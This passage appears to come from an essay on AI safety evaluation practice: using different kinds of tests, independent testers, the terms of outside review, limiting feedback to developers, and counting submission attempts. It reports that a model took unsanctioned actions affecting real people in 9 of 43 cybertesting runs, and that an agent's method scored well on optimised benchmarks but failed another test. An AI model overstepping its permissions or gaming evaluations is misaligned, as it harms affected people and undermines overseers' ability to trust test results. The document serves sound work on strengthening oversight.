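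Developers get better protection if they check a model with a different kind of test from the ones they used in development. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to propose more original methods for reducing sycophancy. Its best method did at least as well as the usual ones on the optimised benchmarks but worse under Petri, so a team without Petri would have had no reason to reject it. This was a single run, but it is direct evidence that a different kind of test can reveal what the optimised scores miss. Data from real use provide another kind of check, which doesn't depend on making an artificial test convincing. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and real use, according to Hsu and Arnesen. However, such data exist only once people are already using the model.

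Independent testers can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. The model had been asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it had real internet access and ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. These incidents were among the reasons Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk. But AISI was measuring hacking ability, not alignment, so the case mainly supports having outsiders test models in varied and realistic conditions. It doesn't show that a secret alignment test would have found the same behaviour.

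An outside review's independence depends on its terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined part of the company's August report. METR worked solely from the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A reviewer with so little access can find weak arguments but can't discover a failure that the developer's own tests missed.

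Testers can also limit what they report to the developer. Bertran and colleagues' research agents did at least as well when they learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best. That is good evidence for ordinary prediction tasks, but Chen and colleagues did not try it on safety tests; their agents saw a score for each benchmark. Developers who learn only that a model failed a safety test may be unable to repair the cause. The tester could instead describe the type of failure without releasing the questions, and the developers could build their own test for it. Their repair would then target the failure that the held-back test had found, so a second test of a different kind should confirm that the repair worked.

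The number of attempts needs a limit too. If a test misses 10% of bad models, a team that submits ten bad candidates has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The tester should therefore record every attempt and consider the number of earlier failures when judging a pass.
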